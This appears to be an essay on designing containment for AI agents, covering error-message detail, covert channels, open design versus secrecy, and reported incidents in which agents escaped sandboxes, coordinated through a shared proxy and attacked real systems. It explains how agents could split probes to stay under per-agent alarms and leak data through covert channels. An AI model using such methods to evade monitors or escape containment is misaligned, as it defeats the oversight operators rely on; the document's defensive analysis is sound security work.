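A short error message blocks the task when the agent needs information that isn't in its own call, such as how to get a missing permission. The operator has to decide whether the agent should be able to get that permission itself. If so, the message can name the login tool, which the agent already has. If not, a short refusal is enough as long as it tells the agent to stop and whom to ask.

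Naming the next step in an error message can also reduce token use. When login details had expired, Xu and Wu's agents used about 13,600 tokens per trial if the message named the login tool and about 14,900 if it gave only the cause. An operator can therefore leave the cause out of the message and keep the instruction, as long as the instruction doesn't itself depend on something hidden.

Developers and their coding agents need the original error when they repair the tool itself. MITRE advises keeping debugging information out of released software, which still lets developers use it in a test version. If that version runs on invented data and a separate network, its errors can include full detail without describing the real system.

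## Should containment depend on what an agent does not know?

Uniform errors, equalised response times and decoys work by keeping a caller ignorant or misinformed, so an operator also needs to consider what happens once the caller learns the truth. A long-standing principle in computer security is that protection should not depend on ignorance of the design. Experts disagree more about whether keeping callers ignorant is still worthwhile as an extra layer, and AI agents change the arguments on both sides.

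### The confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could run somebody else's program without it passing the customer's data to the program's owner. Access controls can't solve this, because the program needs the data to do its job. A leak also tends to leave no evidence, whereas a program that does its job badly at least produces wrong results.

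In one of Lampson's examples, a confined program leaks data through another program's failed writes. The system refuses to let one program write to a file while another is reading it. The confined program can open the file to signal a 1 or leave it closed to signal a 0. Its owner's program then tries to write to the file, and a refusal means 1. With two more files to show when each side is ready, the programs can pass a message of any length without doing anything forbidden.

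In another example, the confined program varies how heavily it uses the machine, and the owner's program measures the slowdown. Lampson used the term "covert channels" for routes like this, which nobody intended to carry information. Noise does not close them, because with suitable coding a message gets through however small the effect is, though perhaps very slowly.

Total isolation would solve the problem, but Lampson judged it impractical because even routine requests to the operating system can leak. He proposed that anything a confined program calls must be trusted or confined too, and that the system must control the remaining channels. In the file example, the system can give the confined program its own copy when someone else wants to write, so the writer never gets a refusal. Where full control is impractical, the operator can limit how much a channel carries. In 1975, Steven Lipner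 thought that closing the covert channels would slow systems down unreasonably.

Lampson was concerned with data getting out of a confined program. Information about the program's surroundings often gets in through the same channels. For example, a program whose write is refused learns that another program is using the file.

### Open design

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should not require secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy captured it. Only the key should be secret, because an army can change a key far more easily than a whole system. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), made "open design" one of their eight design principles. They argued that an open design lets many people review the system and sceptical users check it before relying on it. They also thought it unrealistic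 to keep any widely distributed system secret.

Most facts about infrastructure make poor keys, because they are easy to guess and slow to change. If an outsider learns which database product a company uses, the company may need months to switch, while the owner of an encryption key can replace it in minutes. A few hidden facts resemble keys, such as the random, short-lived port number that the SAD DNS attack infers.

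### How much can an operator keep hidden?

The argument against hiding infrastructure starts from the claim that a capable agent will work out much of it anyway. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, gives an everyday example. He asked Claude Fable 5 to try out a sandboxing product from inside Anthropic's hosted coding environment. In its notes, the agent identified that environment as a small virtual machine run by a program called Firecracker, and concluded that it could not run other virtual machines there. The product failed "as expected", and the agent moved the tests to another hosted service that supported them.

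The agent was doing what Willison had asked. It learned most of this by reading the machine's settings, and the failure only confirmed it, so a uniform error would have hidden very little. *Regulating AI Behavior with a Hypervisor* assumes that a rogue AI may have the same ability and use it to study the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) and even the hardware underneath.

Agents also misjudge their surroundings. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents prepared for a scoring check that did not exist. Such mistakes are a weak argument for secrecy, because an agent still acts on its false beliefs about a system.

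Another objection is that secrecy hides faults from defenders. Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that mistakes which open an unwanted path go unnoticed in normal use, because ordinary users don't try such paths. Someone therefore has to look for these mistakes, but making code public doesn't ensure that anyone will. OpenSSL's code was public, and the faulty fix for Lucky Thirteen stayed in it for more than three years. An operator can also show the full design to staff and outside testers without describing it to the agent. The objection therefore applies mainly to operators who keep reviewers out, and much less to those who withhold the design only from the agent.

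### What secrecy can buy

Saltzer and Schroeder recorded a dissenting view in a footnote, which Levchenko (2017) reproduces in *Principles*, a page for a computer security course. They wrote that people accustomed to military security generally accept that a mechanism must not depend on ignorance, but some would still keep the design secret because secrecy may make breaking in considerably harder and, in particular, raise the risk of detection.

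How long a secret delays an attacker depends on how fast the attacker can guess. Saltzer and Schroeder's example is a four-letter password, which has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. A person making one attempt every five seconds would need about 26 days to try them all. A computer making a million attempts a second would need less than half a second. They also warned that the delay often can't be calculated, because an attacker may look for a programming error instead of guessing, and nobody can predict how long that search will take.

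Time gained through secrecy is useful only if defenders notice the search and act before it ends. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes an agent that reached the internet from a training sandbox. An agent that tried one server name a second could get through a list of 1,000 likely names in under 17 minutes, so hiding those names would not delay it long enough for defenders who take hours to respond. Noticing the search is not enough if defenders don't then prevent the breach. In the Hugging Face case, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a sweep of network ports on 27 June, and responders traced it to the evaluation, but the breach followed about two weeks later.

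Secrecy can also make a system a harder target. Criminals who scan thousands of companies for one outdated program may pass over a server that doesn't reveal its version. This benefit mostly disappears inside a sandbox, because the agent there has one environment and one task rather than thousands of companies to choose from.

All these benefits depend on other barriers holding, which has become harder to assume. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes a test by the security company Trail of Bits in which GPT 5.6-Cyber repeatedly got out of a virtual machine. The tester concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine has too many features that might be exploitable, including the display, to contain an agent with strong hacking skills. If a barrier has an exploitable flaw, hiding details about the barrier only delays an agent that is looking for the flaw.

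### Cheap, tireless and shared probing

A person who probes a system gets bored, and each attempt takes up working time. An agent can keep going at little cost. That weakens secrecy as a source of expense, but it could strengthen it as a source of detection, because a long search creates more chances to notice. If a monitor catches each probe with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance that *N* probes all go unnoticed is

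$$(1-q)^N.$$

If the chance of detecting each probe, *q*, is 1%, then 20 probes all go undetected about 82% of the time, and 500 probes less than 1% of the time. These figures assume that detections are independent, which favours the defender, since a monitor that misses one kind of probe will probably miss all the others like it.

The defender loses much of its advantage when agents share what they learn. Suppose 100 agents in separate sandboxes each need a fact that takes 20 probes to find. If they work alone, they send 2,000 probes, and the monitor is almost certain to catch at least one. If one agent finds the fact and shares it with the rest, they send only 20, and the search will probably go unnoticed.

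Agents can also divide a larger search. With 1,000 names to try, each of the 100 agents needs to try only ten, so an alarm set to go off at an agent's eleventh failure never does. A count of failures across the whole environment would reach 1,000. The operator's limit on leaked information has the same weakness. If each agent may receive ten yes-or-no answers, 100 agents that share notes may receive up to 1,000 bits.

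### How serious is an error that reveals too much?

Bug-bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report flaws, often exclude detailed error messages unless the reporter can show that they cause harm. Automated scanners find such messages everywhere, and paying for each one would waste money and reviewers' time on mostly useless reports. AWS responded similarly to Unit 42's findings about role names.

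The opposing view is that a leak is a step in a larger attack. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) divides attacks on language-model applications into stages, including reconnaissance, in which the attacker gets the model to reveal its assets, connected services and capabilities. In ordinary malware attacks, reconnaissance usually comes before the break-in, but here it comes after the attacker has hijacked the model and relies on the model's ability to reason about the information it can access. A detailed error that would be harmless on a public web page may therefore be more useful to an attacker when it reaches an agent with tools.

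Suppose an attacker has a method that works against only one of eight database products, and a wrong choice of target gets the attacker blocked. Without a leak, a random choice succeeds one time in eight. An error that names the product makes success certain. If the attacker can try all eight targets, success is certain either way, and the error saves only a little time. A revealing message is therefore most serious when the attacker has few guesses, and a severity rating based only on the message will not reflect this.

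Agents give reasons to rate a leak lower and reasons to rate it higher. They can guess with little effort, so each leaked fact is less valuable because the agent could have found it anyway. But the low effort also makes it worthwhile to combine small weaknesses that a person would have ignored. Willison describes how the company Parameter Labs took over ChatGPT accounts by chaining several weaknesses in the way the site displayed untrusted content. None of them was a detailed error message, but the case shows how serious a chain of weaknesses can be. OpenAI paid $5,000 for the finding, which Willison considered a bit cheap.

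Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. A leaked detail mainly makes failure more likely. The bounty programmes' position is therefore easiest to defend for systems whose operators have already limited the possible damage, and hardest to defend for an agent that holds powerful credentials.

### Green on whether sandboxing is enough

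Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, takes up the wider question in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026), where he presents himself as mostly refereeing other people's arguments about AI safety. His main case is the OpenAI incident, in which each agent's only permitted route out was a shared proxy for downloading software packages. The agents found previously unknown flaws in the proxy and turned it into a message board, where they divided up work. Green notes that an OpenAI team saw an agent posting there in late May, but the company didn't act until early July, after the agents' traffic had crashed the proxy.

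This is another case of Lampson's confinement problem. OpenAI had put the agents in separate sandboxes, but they all used one proxy that could store what one agent wrote and show it to another. Hiding the layout from the agents would have helped little, because they had to know about the proxy to do their work.

Green also applies the argument outside laboratories. The agents' messages changed what the recipients did, and he calls this and text that can hijack an agent "the two halves of a worm", a program that copies itself from one machine to the next. Personal agents that read email, Slack messages and shared documents have the same ingredients, even though each runs separately. He adds that OpenAI's researchers have shown that models will pass on self-replicating instructions, but that nobody has yet seen this in the wild.

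In July, before Green's essay appeared, the security researcher Thomas Ptacek argued that the escape was surprising only to people who assumed OpenAI had better sandboxes. Willison quotes him as saying that a freely available model from 2025, with suitable software around it, could do the same in most networks. On this view, the remedy is better engineering. Green reports that OpenAI rebuilt the crashed proxy without fixing an operating system flaw that had been public for weeks, which gives the view some support.

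Better engineering would not solve every problem, however. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, also expects agents to probe their containers, but it distinguishes what an agent can reach from what it may do there. It describes a gym-booking agent whose permissions limited which service it could call but not whose reservations it could change. Even a perfect sandbox would not have stopped that agent, because it was using a service it was supposed to use. The worm Green describes would also spread through permitted services. Ptacek's explanation fits the sandbox escape better than it fits these cases.

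### Telling agents their limits

An agent that doesn't know its limits may discover them by running into them. Xu and Wu found that agents mostly stopped once they knew of a rate limit, which gives some indirect support for stating limits openly, though repeating a permitted call is different from looking for a way out of containment.

Giving an agent a false description of its limits can be worse than giving it none. After the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found six runs, across three incidents, in which Claude had attacked real organisations' systems. According to Willison, the cause was much the same as in Irregular's exercise: the instructions wrongly said there was no internet access, so Claude treated whatever it could reach as part of the simulation.

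Those instructions described a barrier, so they stopped being true when the barrier failed. A rule such as "attack only the machines on this list" would have applied with or without a connection. Operators should therefore tell an agent what it may do, even when they believe the sandbox makes anything else impossible.

One objection is that a hijacked agent will ignore the rule and use the description to find targets. That risk depends largely on the wording. For an agent that orders spare parts for a factory, the instructions can name the parts catalogue and the order form, then add that the network refuses everything else and that the agent should report a refusal instead of working around it. This reveals two names that the agent needs anyway. Telling the agent not to touch the payroll server, however, would reveal that a payroll server exists.

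### Designing for an agent that knows the system

Kerckhoffs's principle suggests that a sandbox should contain an agent even if the agent has a complete and accurate diagram of the sandbox. Keeping the diagram private may still be sensible.

Shared services are a good place to start. Saltzer and Schroeder advised minimizing the mechanisms that users share, because each one is a possible path for information between them. Agents that need a store of software packages can each have their own, or they can share one that none of them can write to. A shared read-only store may still leak a little information through download times, as shared caches do, but much less than agents could pass through a message board.

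Denial by default means that the system refuses everything it has not expressly allowed. Saltzer and Schroeder preferred this because a user soon complains when an operator forgets to allow something, while access that an operator forgot to forbid works and may go unnoticed.

An allowlist has to control what a program can reach. Willison distrusts lists of "safe" commands after a case in which Snowflake's Cortex Agent ran a file-reading command without approval, although an attacker had hidden a harmful command inside it. He prefers controls that operate outside the agent. In the sandboxes he released in November 2026, a proxy can add the real credential to a request on its way out, so code inside the sandbox never holds it, and even an agent that fully understands the setup can't read it from there.

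Stricter refusals also block more tasks, and agents are most likely to explore when their tasks are blocked. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) quotes what one agent wrote before the Hugging Face break-in: "We are stuck. Perhaps answer online?" Operators can check beforehand that a task is possible with the tools and access provided, but they also have to act on the result. Anthropic acknowledged in August 2026 that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, which left those environments in use for longer.

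Some tasks will turn out to be impossible, so an agent must be allowed to finish by reporting that a task can't be done and explaining why. Training should reward correct reports of impossible tasks, without giving the same reward for giving up on possible ones. In use, an agent should be able to save its partial work, undo half-finished changes and hand the task to a person.

Containment controls must not prevent an agent from stopping a harmful program. The security researcher Johann Rehberger tricked Claude Code into starting a malicious program while it was in auto mode, which decides whether commands may run without a person's approval. Willison reports that in a few runs Claude noticed and tried to stop the program, but auto mode, which had allowed the program to start, blocked the command to end it.
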